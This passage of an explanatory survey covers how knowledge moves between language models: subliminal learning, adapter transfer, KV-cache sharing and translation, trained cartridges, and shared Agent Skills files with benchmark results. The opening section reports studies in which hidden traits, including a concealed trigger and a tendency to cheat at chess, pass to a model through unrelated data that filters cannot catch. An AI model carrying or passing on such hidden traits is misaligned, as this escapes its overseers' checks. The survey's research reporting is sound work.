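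Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect also depends on the adapter's rank and on the instructions that surround the data. They trained one Qwen model on numbers from a sender that loved wolves, with the Qwen model's standard opening instruction in place. The model then mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction, but in only 13% without it. They found no effect when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer this way in a small model, so adapters are not essential.

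Cloud's team found little sign of transfer between models with different bases. Later results are less clear-cut, but the effect is usually much weaker than between models that share one:

| Study | What passed through unrelated data | Same base | Different base |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Naming the cat as favourite animal | 57% to 80% of answers | A few percent of answers |
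| Tang and colleagues | Preference for an animal, in small models | Typical rise of 35.3 points | Typical rise of 0.8 points |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Accuracy at counting letters | From 27% to between 44% and 60% | No improvement |

In the first of these experiments, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave a Qwen model and a Llama model the same million number lists from a Qwen sender. Before training, the Llama model never named the cat in 1,000 answers, so even a few percent is a real effect. Tang's figures include only runs where the receiver showed more of the preference than any comparison model. That happened in 97% of runs when the sender and receiver were the same model, but in only 19% when they differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer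 between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction.

Tang and colleagues found that a shared base no longer gave a consistent advantage when the receiver learned from the sender's full probabilities. This is partly because a sender with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, and the receiver can copy this directly. When the team hid animal names during training, much less of the preference passed between copies of one model, and almost none passed from a small model to a larger one.

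Subliminal learning can transfer skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model (the sender) to predict the outputs of a small random network, a task it could not have met before. A second copy (the receiver) then trained on the sender's probabilities for ordinary text, with all digits and related words removed. The receiver's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the sender and 27% for a simple straight-line formula. When the receiver trained only on the sender's written words, it learned to answer with four numbers but could not predict the network's outputs.

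Another experiment was similar to the French example, but the behavior was hidden. The sender had learned to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. The receiver trained only on number lists, and then answered in French 23.5% of the time when a question contained such a name and never otherwise. In a third experiment, a receiver trained on numbers from a model that cheats at chess tried to cheat in 58% of its games, up from 11%.

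A shared base lets the receiver use the sender's files directly, but it also creates a risk for someone who wants to transfer only one skill. Distillation between models with the same base may pass on preferences and bad habits that no filter can find in the data. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that a trait could pass to a model even through a judge's scores, but detected no transfer when the judge used a different base model. Distilling a skill into a model with a different base takes more training, but usually transfers fewer of the sender's hidden traits.

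### Making skills portable from the start

Developers can avoid some translation by planning for the move when they train a skill. Gu and colleagues noticed that Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 differ mainly in the parts of each layer that store knowledge, while the parts that draw information from earlier tokens are similar. They therefore switched off random pieces of the knowledge-storing parts while training an adapter on Qwen2, so that the adapter could not rely too much on any of those pieces.

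After being moved to Qwen2.5, such an adapter scored 84.6% on the school word problems, compared with 40% for an ordinary adapter and 84.9% for one trained on Qwen2.5 itself. This is much better than the translation methods achieved, but it applies to successive versions of one model, not to models with different designs.

Robotics researchers also have to plan for different bodies. Two robot arms may have different joints, so the joint angles that lift a cup with one arm could knock it over with the other. The Open X-Embodiment Collaboration (2023) combined recordings from 22 kinds of robot. For its main experiments, it described actions by how the gripper moved, turned and opened, instead of by joint angles. This gave robots with different arms a common format, although the same numbers could still produce different movements on different robots.

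The researchers used these recordings to train a model called RT-2-X and tested it on a Google robot. Some of the test tasks appeared only in recordings of a smaller robot arm called WidowX. RT-2-X succeeded in 76% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 27% for an earlier model trained without the other robots' recordings. When the researchers left the WidowX recordings out of the training, RT-2-X's success rate fell to 43%. Much of the Google robot's improvement on these tasks therefore came from recordings of a robot with a different body.

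In September 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 1.5, which extended this to more varied bodies. The model controls a pair of tabletop arms called ALOHA 2, a larger pair of Franka arms, and Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik. The company reported that the model could do tasks on the Franka arms and the humanoid that it had been taught only on the ALOHA arms, and that skills also transferred in the other direction.

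In these robot systems, skills transfer within one model that has learned from several bodies, so there is no separate skill file to translate. Each robot can use the shared skill because the model has already learned to control that robot. A robot with an unfamiliar body would usually have to supply recordings of its own movements before it could use the skill.

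## Sending the contents of working memory instead of text

A mind often needs what another mind has just worked out rather than a lasting skill. For example, a model that found conflicting clauses in a 200-page contract could send a second model its KV cache instead of a written summary. If the second model is a copy of the first, it could carry on as though it had read the contract itself.

### How large a working memory is

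When a model processes a new token, each layer computes a query, a list of numbers that represents what the token needs from the earlier text. The layer compares the query with every earlier token's key, then takes a weighted average of the values:

aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Here q is the query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of each list. Researchers call this operation attention. Suppose the question is how many days' notice the supplier must give under the contract, and three earlier tokens, "thirty", "supplier" and "the", have scores q·k/√d of 4, 1 and 0. Their weights are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the result comes almost entirely from the value for "thirty".

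Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, has 36 layers, stores keys and values for 8 heads in each, and uses 128 numbers per head, according to Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*. With one set of numbers for keys and another for values, at 2 bytes per number, the cache takes up

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token

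The model's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂(150,000), or about 17 bits. The cache uses 1,179,648 bits per token, nearly 70,000 times as many.

At four characters per token, the contract has about 150,000 tokens. A cache of this shape would take 22 gigabytes, compared with 600 kilobytes for the text. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second could send the cache in under half a second, whereas a model writing 100 tokens per second would need 25 minutes to write a text as long as the contract.

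### Why a copy can rebuild the cache from the text

Almost all of those bits are redundant. The model computed every key and value from the text by fixed arithmetic, so a second copy with the same weights will compute the same cache from the same text, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion weights. They removed the cache and had each model recompute its keys and values whenever it needed them. Every model wrote exactly the same 30 tokens as it had with the cache. In the notation of information theory,

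H(cache | text, weights) = 0

which means that anyone who has the text and the weights has no uncertainty left about the cache. The 22 gigabytes therefore contain no more information about the contract than the 600 kilobytes do. If the sender wrote out pages of reasoning as it worked, those tokens are in its cache too, and a copy can rebuild that part from the written reasoning.

Sending the cache still saves the receiver the work of reading. A model does about two operations per weight for each token, so 8 billion weights and 150,000 tokens require 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, plus more for attention. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need at least 6 seconds, so sending the cache is quicker over the data-centre link. Over a typical American home connection, the cache would take about 11 minutes to arrive, so it would be quicker to send the text and let the receiver read it.

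Companies that run chatbots already store and reload caches so that a model doesn't have to reread a long document for every question. *Contextra* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving a large cache from storage back to the processor can become a severe bottleneck. For one Google model, Qasim and colleagues stored 5 kilobytes of activations per token instead of 136 kilobytes of keys and values, and recomputed the rest. In some tests, this was up to five times faster than reading the stored cache.

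A cache gives the receiver new information only if the receiver couldn't have computed it. This may happen when the sender has read text that its message leaves out, or when the sender has different weights, which hold knowledge the receiver lacks. But if the weights differ, the cache is in the sender's own format, and the receiver can't use it without a translation.

### How Cache-to-Cache translates between models

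In October 2025, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a network to do this. The sender and receiver both read the same question, and then:

1. The program matches their tokens. The two models may divide a word differently, so it pairs each of the receiver's tokens with the sender's token that covers most of the same text.
2. It matches their layers, starting with the last layer of each model and working backwards.
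3. At each matched layer, a small network called a fuser takes both models' keys and values and computes a change to the receiver's.
4. Each layer has a gate, which training sets to open or closed. Where the gate is open, the program adds the change to the receiver's cache.
5. The receiver writes its answer using the altered cache.

The team trained only the fuser, on 500,000 general examples, and left both language models unchanged. They tested it on four sets of multiple-choice questions covering science, general knowledge and Chinese examinations. The receiver was a very small Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, and they tried three senders. For comparison, they had each sender write an analysis of the question for the receiver to read.

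On its own, the receiver averaged 37.0%. It averaged between 42.4% and 45.8% with the written analyses, and between 46.6% and 48.8% with Cache-to-Cache. Cache-to-Cache beat text by 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the sender. It was also 2.5 times faster on average, because the sender didn't have to write anything. In one test, exchanging text took 1,596 milliseconds per question, including 1,312 for the sender to write 80 tokens. Cache-to-Cache took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the fuser.

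But the fuser had been trained to improve the receiver's answers, and the text channel had no training at all. To find out how much the sender contributed, Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the receiver without any sender, and trained a fuser between two copies of the receiver. Averaged over the four tests, the results were:

| What the receiver had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 37.0% |
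| Fine-tuning on the same examples | 41.5% |
| A written analysis from another model | 42.6% |
| A fuser and the cache of its own copy | 46.4% |
| A fuser and the cache of another model | 48.0% |

Pairing the receiver with a copy of itself produced 86% of the total improvement, even though the copy contains no information that the receiver lacks. It also did better than a written analysis from a different model. Using a different sender added only about 1.5 points. Fu's team compares self-pairing to giving a model extra rounds of internal processing. The fuser was also large, with 478 million weights compared with the receiver's 600 million.

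The receiver still needed its own cache. When the program replaced that cache with the translated one instead of adding to it, average accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The fuser was adjusting the receiver's own representation of the question rather than supplying a memory that could replace it. Fu and colleagues also found that a much weaker sender can mislead a stronger receiver, and that each pair of models needs its own fuser.

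### Mixing and translating caches without a shared design

Khare tried to avoid training altogether by mixing two caches in a fixed proportion:

C = θC_sender + (1 − θ)C_receiver

This requires caches of the same shape. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B meet this condition, as do two smaller Qwen models. Khare compared the mixture with a one-sentence hint from the sender, and with replacing the receiver's cache entirely (θ = 1). The figures are averages over four sets of multiple-choice questions:

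| Sender and receiver (billions of weights) | Receiver alone | Hint in text | Best mixture | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 4 | 69.0% | 72.5% | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| 4 to 8 | 73.6% | 75.6% | 74.3% | 35.5% |
| 1.7 to 0.6 | 42.1% | 44.5% | 46.1% | 21.2% |
| 0.6 to 1.7 | 56.5% | 52.6% | 57.0% | 21.3% |

The mixture helped small receivers most, but text did better when the sender had 4 billion parameters and the receiver had 8 billion. These results slightly overstate the benefit of mixing, because they use whichever proportion scored best on each test. With the 8-billion-parameter sender, the first word of an answer arrived up to 12.2 times sooner than with a text hint, but the complete answer arrived only about 1.5 times sooner.

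Full replacement is the closest of these to handing over a memory, and it failed badly in three of the four pairings. In the fourth, the 4-billion-parameter model could make considerable use of the 8-billion-parameter model's raw cache without having been trained to. The reverse transfer failed, so having caches of the same shape is not enough for a transfer to work.

In *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) got replacement to work between models from different companies. They gave the receiver a translated cache of a passage, but not the passage itself, and then asked it questions about the passage. The models were versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 3 to 4 billion weights, and their caches differ in shape.

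Lee's team identified two ways translation can go wrong. If the program inserts translated keys and values in an early layer, small errors can grow as they pass through the many later layers. If it inserts them in a late layer, few layers remain to correct the errors. The team trained several translators for each pair of models and a selector that chooses among them for each token. They also trained the system to make the receiver's later activations match those it would have had if it had read the passage.

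On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, receivers averaged 57.6%, which was 95% of their score when they read the text themselves. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 39.1%. The comparison put Cache-to-Cache at a disadvantage because it used the version that replaces the receiver's cache, and that version had already failed in Fu's own tests. Translation quality also varied by subject. When Gemma sent its cache to Llama, accuracy on medical research questions fell from 71.7% to 44.3%.

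The natural baseline for this kind of system is a receiver that reads the passage itself. A perfect translator would save the receiver from reading the passage but would not necessarily help it understand it better.

### What happens when the cache belongs to another question

If a cache helps because it contains the sender's analysis, a cache from a different question should help much less. Two teams have tested this on LatentMAS, a system Jiaru Zou and colleagues introduced in 2025, in which copies of one model work on a problem in turn. Each copy feeds its last layer's activations back into its own input instead of writing tokens, then passes its cache to the next copy. Zou's team reported an average improvement of 2.8% over copies that exchange text.

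Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, gave the receiver either the cache for the question it was answering or the cache for another question. They used three ordinary tests that the receiver could attempt alone, and one test on facts that only the sender had seen. These were random pairings such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to choose the right name from four. With Qwen3-8B, the results were:

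| Questions | Cache for this question | Cache for another question |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairings only the sender had seen | 100% | 11% |
| School word problems | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Hard science questions | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Medical examination questions | 75.2% | 74.8% |

When the receiver needed the sender's facts, the cache delivered them perfectly. When given the wrong cache, the receiver scored well below chance because it relied on that cache, and about 64% of its answers matched the wrong cache's pairings. On the ordinary tests, changing the question the sender had analysed made no detectable difference.

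The receiver did need something in that position. On the medical questions, filling the cache with zeros reduced accuracy by 14.7 points, while substituting another question's cache reduced it by only 0.4. Someone who compared the real cache only with a zeroed one might have concluded that the sender's medical reasoning added 14.7 points.

In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that the sender's analysis helped more on competition mathematics. Passing the sender's cache raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points, while passing a cache from a different problem raised it by 8.3, so the remaining 6.7 points depended on the cache matching the problem. With Qwen3-8B, most of the gain remained when the cache came from a different problem. Cheng and colleagues point out that this test used only one random seed, so the split is uncertain.

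Even the 6.7 points may not have come from information the receiver lacked. The receiver had the same weights and the same problem as the sender, so with enough time it could have done the sender's calculations itself. Zhang and Emu therefore also compared the sender's cache with one the receiver produced using the same amount of computing. They found that a cache's content can be useful even when a separate sender isn't needed to produce it.

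Extra bandwidth could also make little difference on these tests. The answer to a four-choice question carries at most 2 bits. The 80-token analyses in Fu's experiment had perhaps 320 characters, or 320 bits at 1 bit per character, which is more than enough to state the answer and give a reason. A receiver that already gets 94% of questions right can gain at most 6 percentage points from any message, whether it is 40 bytes or 22 gigabytes. A more detailed copy of the sender's analysis will not help if the analysis is wrong.

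Other experiments suggest that receivers use only a small part of what a cache contains. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent caches between two copies of Qwen3-4B and blanked out parts of them. Each cache has 288 parts, one for each of the 8 heads in each of the 36 layers. When the receiver could also see the question, keeping only the 10 most useful parts gave 88.3% accuracy on school word problems, compared with 91.7% with all 288. Accuracy on science and algebra was almost unchanged.

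*KVMARK* (2026) describes a system that sends only 10% to 20% of the token positions in a cache, and Zhang and Emu note that compressed caches sometimes match or outperform full ones. Other methods send much less than a cache. Some of those surveyed in *Beyond tokens* (2026) send activations from one or more layers, and one, CIPHER, sends a weighted average over possible tokens. This average preserves some of the model's uncertainty about the next word, which ordinary text leaves out.

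In some experiments, the receiver was also more accurate with a cache than with text, so saving work may not be the main benefit of caches. In *Agent Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) passed reasoning between copies of Qwen3-8B as text or as a cache, and inserted irrelevant sentences into it. With 10 such sentences, the receiver solved 47% of the problems from text and 93% from the cache. On questions about very long documents, it scored 51.6% from text and 61.3% from the cache.

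Yet Jin's method assumes that a copy will behave almost the same way whether it receives the text or the cache. If so, the large gaps must come from how the experiment presented the material, not from extra information. For example, a receiver that reads a message as text has already processed its own instructions, and these change the keys and values it computes for the message. The sender computed its cache without those instructions. Testing the text version with better instructions would show whether they close the gap.

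Implementation details can matter more than the choice of channel. *RELAY* (2026) reports an error in how the LatentMAS code handled several questions at once. Correcting it raised accuracy on a set of school word problems from 78.7% to 91.7%. In a rerun on 900 questions from three tests, the corrected system averaged 93.1%, a single model working alone averaged 95.6%, and copies that exchanged text averaged 96.2%. The copies that exchanged text used about 2,277 tokens per question, compared with 741 for the single model.

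### When the sender has read something the receiver has not

The random pairings show that caches are most useful when the sender has information the receiver needs. That information can spread within a cache. Fu and colleagues gave a model some worked examples before a question, which raised accuracy from 58.4% to 63.4%. When they then deleted the examples' part of the cache and kept only the keys and values for the question, accuracy was still 62.3%, because reading the examples had changed how the model stored the question. A copy of the model that read only the question would have computed a different cache.

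The sender must share much more of the cache to convey new material than to supplement a question the receiver can see. When Chen's receiver couldn't see the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 of the 288 parts, and recovered only when the team kept more. Most of the cache may therefore seem redundant in one test but be needed in another.

Methods differ greatly in how well they convey such material. Cheng and colleagues repeated the random-pairing test with the Cache-to-Cache fuser that Fu's team had released. The receiver scored 23.0% with the right cache and 22.7% with the wrong one, which gives no sign that any facts were transferred. It scored 99.8% when the facts were in its text. However, Fu's team trained the fuser with both models reading the same input, so the test goes beyond what they designed it to do. With KVComm, which sends only some layers of a cache, the scores were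 31.6% for the right cache and 22.6% for the wrong one.

Chen's team built an adapter for pairs of different models that works without the receiver seeing the sender's input. Because each key includes its token's position in the text, the adapter removes the position, translates the key, and then adds the position back in the receiver's format. The team trained the adapter first to reproduce the cache the receiver would have computed from the same text, and then to help the receiver answer questions.

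They tested the adapter on six pairings of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. When only the sender saw the school word problems, the receiver solved 82% to 91% of them with the translated cache and 19% to 57% with a message written by the sender. This comparison is weak because the sender could have copied each short problem into its message. When both models saw the question, the adapter did better than text on the three kinds of task it was trained on, by 6 to 22 points on competition mathematics. Text did better on two kinds of task the adapter was not trained on, a general-knowledge test and, in five of the six pairings, medical questions.

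A more realistic test used three AI agents. Two of them each read a relevant document along with irrelevant ones, before anyone had asked a question. The third then received a question that required both relevant documents. In principle, a cache is useful here because a summary written before the question is known may leave out information needed to answer it.

With 8-billion-weight senders and a 4-billion-weight receiver, 56.0% of the answers matched the correct one exactly. The score was 23.8% when the senders forwarded their documents as text, and 35.9% when the receiver had all the documents and the question from the start. The forwarded documents were complete, so the caches could not have contained more information about them than the text did. But Chen and colleagues had trained the adapter on this task, while the receiver that read text had no such training, which could account for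 much of the difference.

In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the evidence needed to answer a question evenly between the sender and receiver. Both saw the question, but one might have, for example, a passage explaining a scientific effect and the other a description of a situation where it applies.

The XKV system summarises the sender's and receiver's caches and combines the summaries. It then uses the result to update each position in the receiver's cache, so what the receiver gets depends partly on what it already has. XKV reduces the sender's entire text to between one and three summaries per head in each layer, so it uses very little of the cache's nominal bandwidth.

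The team tried all nine pairings of three small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on five sets of questions. XKV averaged 52.4, compared with 48.9 when the sender wrote a message, and was 6.8 times faster. Text was slightly better on one of the five sets, which asked science questions that combine two facts. Text also averaged higher when Llama sent to Gemma, at 44.3 against 43.0.

These results are the best evidence here that a cache can convey what a written message leaves out. But the gain in accuracy is 3.5 points, and XKV, unlike the text channel, was trained on the correct answers. A stricter comparison would train one receiver to answer from the sender's messages and another to answer from the original evidence. If the original text is available, forwarding it loses nothing and lets a model of any design read it.

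### A trained cache for a body of documents

A cache can also serve as a longer-lasting memory. If a law firm's staff ask thousands of questions about the same contract, each running copy of the model needs the 22-gigabyte cache while it answers. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and Arora (2025) replaced such a cache with a much smaller one, called a cartridge, that they trained in advance. A copy of the model can load a document's cartridge and answer questions about the document without reading it.

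The team calls the training method self-study, and it is a form of distillation:

1. The model reads the documents and writes conversations about them. Some of the instructions in *Cartridges* ask for questions about a particular date or name, and others for questions that combine the document with outside knowledge.
2. One copy of the model, which can see the documents, gives its probabilities for each next token in these conversations.
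3. Another copy sees only the cartridge. Training adjusts the keys and values in the cartridge, leaving the model's weights unchanged, until the second copy's probabilities are close to the first's.

Unlike in ordinary cache compression, the keys and values in the cartridge need not correspond to particular words in the documents. Training can adjust them to whatever numbers make the model answer well. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that training a cartridge to predict the documents' text worked less well than self-study.

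In the team's tests, models with cartridges answered about as well as models that had the full documents in their input. Stanford HAI's *Offline Studying Shrinks the Cost of Contextually Aware AI* reports that cartridges used almost 40 times less memory and let the system produce more than 25 times as many words per second. A 40-fold reduction would shrink the contract's cache from 22 gigabytes to about 550 megabytes, still roughly 900 times the size of the text.

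A cartridge is probably the closest thing in current systems to a finished piece of study that one mind can hand to another. The sender studies the documents once, and every copy of the same model can use the result immediately. Any copy that had the documents could repeat the self-study, so the file again saves computation but contains no new information about the contract. Because self-study takes much longer than reading, a cartridge saves more computation than an ordinary cache, but it is worth making only if people will ask many questions about the documents.

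Later methods try to reduce this computing time. Baseten (2026) describes Attention Matching, which calculates a compact cache directly instead of adjusting it in many small steps. However, it works best with questions from a self-study phase, which adds minutes of computing for each text. Baseten's own method, STILL, trains a separate network to compress caches while the language model's weights stay fixed.

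Combining cartridges is harder. A lawyer might want to load one for the contract and another for the relevant regulations. Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that a model could use separately trained cartridges together without further training. But *Cartridges at Scale* found that simply mixing them reduced performance to near chance, and proposed a method for training cartridges across a large document collection instead. Until such a method works for cartridges that different people made independently, a model that needs both documents may do better to read one of them as text.

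## Skills and notes that agents share as written files

A file can contain language, though the argument contrasts the two. AI developers now share many skills as folders of written instructions. A computer copies the folder exactly in a fraction of a second, and the receiving model reads it as text. The folder leaves out whatever its author couldn't put into words, but models with quite different designs can use it.

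The folders are for AI agents, which are language models connected to a harness, a program that lets them run commands, open files and use other software.

### How an agent finds and reads a skill

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced a format called Agent Skills in October 2025. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which has a name and a short description followed by instructions. The folder can also hold reference documents, templates and programs. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares building a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee.

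An agent may have many skills installed, and reading them all could fill its context window, the most text it can take in at once. It therefore reads a skill in stages. The company's documentation, Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, gives the example of a skill for handling PDF files:

1. At startup, the harness adds each skill's name and description to the model's input, at about 100 tokens per skill.
2. A user asks for a summary of a PDF. The request matches the skill's description, so the model opens SKILL.md, which adds up to 5,000 tokens.
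3. The instructions mention a separate guide to filling in forms. A summary doesn't require it, so the model leaves that file closed.
4. The model follows the instructions. If they call for a program in the folder, the model runs it and reads only the output.

With a hundred skills installed, the descriptions take up about 10,000 tokens, while the full instructions could take up 500,000. Even the descriptions can become too long, so OpenAI's coding agent Codex limits the list to about 2% of the context window, according to its documentation, *Agent Skills*. In a window of 200,000 tokens, that leaves room for about 40 descriptions of 100 tokens each. If there are more, Codex shortens the descriptions and may leave some skills off the list.

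None of this changes the receiver's weights. The instructions stay in its KV cache while it works, and it has to read them again in a new session.

According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 platforms had adopted the format by October 2026, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor. Developers had published a million skills, and users had installed them nearly 280 million times. Anthropic then gave the standard to a foundation that it had started with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

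A second standard sets out how to package skills with connections to outside software, so that developers no longer need a separate package for each company's agent. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes the standard, which Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all back.

Bostrom expected minds to need a standard format before they could exchange what they know, but Agent Skills standardises little beyond the folder's layout and the two required fields. The rest can be written in ordinary language because all these models have learned to read it.

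### How much written skills help

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software engineering. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours, and a program checked every result. Each agent attempted each task three times with relevant skills installed and three times without. People had written the skills independently of the tests, and reviewers rejected any that gave away a task's answer.

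The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The largest gains came on tasks where the agents lacked specific expertise. One task was to identify flood-risk stations from measurements of river flow. Without a skill, the agents improvised statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The skill specified the distribution that US government hydrologists use and how to calculate it, which raised the success rate to 68.5%. Skills helped less in software engineering (11.6 points) and mathematics (9.7 points), where the models probably already knew more of what they needed.

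These gains are probably larger than most users would see. Li's team rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and chose skills that averaged 10.1 out of 12 on its quality scale, compared with 6.2 for published skills overall. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that most evidence comes from agents given the right skill for the task, whereas agents in ordinary use have to choose from whatever skills are installed. The SkillsBench tasks have also changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes, so results from different studies are hard to compare.

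Skills helped less when a task had more of them or their instructions were longer. Success rates rose by 18 to 19 points on average for tasks with one to three skills, but by 10.1 points for tasks with four or more. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7 points. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the amount of instruction may not be the cause. But skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points, and in some of these runs the skill led the agent away from a simpler method that worked.

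Li and colleagues also had models write their own skills. One session examined the task and wrote a skill without solving it. A fresh session then attempted the task using only that skill.

| Agent | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Skills people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

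The models did worse with their own skills than with none, but bad content was only part of the reason. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the team examined, the agent never opened the skill, so its content can't have affected the result. In one Claude Code task, writing the skill took up the whole run. Other skills were bad, such as one for measuring vital signs by radar. It left out a cross-check that the human-written skill included, and the model's program accepted implausible results.

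The models also had little new to write down, because they wrote each skill before attempting the task. It could contain only what they already knew and what they noticed in the task's files. A second copy of the model with the same files could have worked out much the same things without the skill.

### Skills that agents build from experience

Agents can pass on what they learn from attempting tasks and seeing the results. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google that collects these lessons. An agent attempts a set of practice tasks, and another model reads the records and updates a wiki of common mistakes and successful strategies. A third model uses the wiki to write or edit a skill, and the system keeps the change only if the agent's score improves on a separate set of tasks. The wiki also lists rejected changes so that the third model doesn't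 propose them again.

The researchers tested this on mathematics, web search, spreadsheets, long documents and simulated household chores. The resulting skills raised the average score from 26.2% to 38.5% for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, from 39.4% to 63.3% for one with 27 billion, and from 49.5% to 68.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Much of the improvement came from the wiki. On four of the five kinds of task, Gemini averaged 63.7% with skills developed using the wiki and 48.7% with skills developed without it.

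They then gave some models' skills to other models. These are the scores on spreadsheet tasks:

| Receiver | No skills | Skills from Qwen 4B | Skills from Qwen 27B | Skills from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B | 14.6% | 21.1% | 33.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen 9B | 24.3% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 27B | 40.8% | 40.6% | 81.7% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 31B | 48.3% | 37.1% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5% | 18.1% | 63.4% | 76.6% |

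The 27-billion-weight model's skills helped every model that received them, including two from other model families. But the smallest model's skills cut Gemini's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. They included workarounds for the small model's weaknesses, and one of these, keeping Python commands to a single line, stopped Gemini from writing complete programs. They also required extra checks that used up Gemini's limited number of steps.

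On mathematics, the smallest model's skills transferred much better, raising Gemma's score from 33.9% to 73.1%. Skills developed from Gemma's own experience raised it to only 56.7%. Translated adapters mostly changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, although those tests left less room for improvement.

Sharing skills as text also assumes that the receiver can use them. On questions about long documents, the skills that the smallest model wrote lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5%, but raised the 27-billion-weight model's score from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model could develop a useful search procedure but often failed to follow it when the documents were long.

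*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the experience of several agents, somewhat like Bostrom's synchronised copies. In a six-day simulation, eight users' agents worked on tasks during the day. At night, a model read the records of their work and proposed changes to a shared set of skills. The system tested these changes, and every agent received the successful ones the next morning. Sharing skills this way avoids the dilution that comes from averaging weights, because all eight agents can read a lesson that only one of them learned.

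Scores rose by 6 to 12 points in the four task categories that the team reported, but some of these gains are doubtful. The score for safety tasks rose from 24% to 32% after a night when the system only retested its existing skills. Of the 11.8 points gained on search tasks, 4.6 also came after such a night. Chance could explain both increases. The clearest gains followed the first night, when the system added simple rules such as checking that a file exists before processing it. It accepted no changes on the last two nights.

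Agents can also perform worse with a library of skills than with an empty one. In *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026), a team of agents scored 50.2 on questions that require combining several facts. The team scored 46.7 with a library that one method had built from practice on such questions, and 53.4 with a library built by a different method.

### One procedure in three formats

Suppose a law firm wants to give a model with 8 billion weights a procedure for checking payment terms in French supply contracts. The model must list every payment deadline, compare each one with the delivery date, flag any deadline more than 60 days after delivery and cite the clause. The written procedure takes up 4.8 kilobytes, or about 1,200 tokens, the median size of the SKILL.md files that Li and colleagues collected.

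| | Page of instructions | Rank-16 adapter | KV cache of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 4.8 kilobytes | About 88 megabytes | About 177 megabytes |
| How to make it | Someone who knows the procedure writes it | Train it on examples, or generate it from the page | Have the model read the page |
| Which models can use it | Any model that can follow the instructions | Models with the same base | Models with the same weights |
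| Whether a person can read it | Yes | No | No |
| How to correct it | Edit the page | Train or generate it again | Edit the page and have the model read it again |

The cache has little advantage for a text this short. On the same chip as in the contract example, the model can read the page in about a twentieth of a second, while downloading the cache over a typical American home connection would take more than 5 seconds.

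With an adapter, the model doesn't have to read 1,200 tokens in every new session. If the firm trains the adapter on hundreds of contracts that its lawyers have checked, it may also learn judgements that nobody wrote on the page. An adapter generated from the page alone can't learn those judgements, but it may still make the model follow the instructions more reliably, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests on household chores.

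The page is much easier to correct than an adapter. If the firm reduces its limit from 60 days to 45, anyone can find the number on the page and change it. An adapter doesn't store the limit in one place, so the firm would have to make a new adapter and test whether the model still sometimes applies the old rule.

### What written files can and cannot carry

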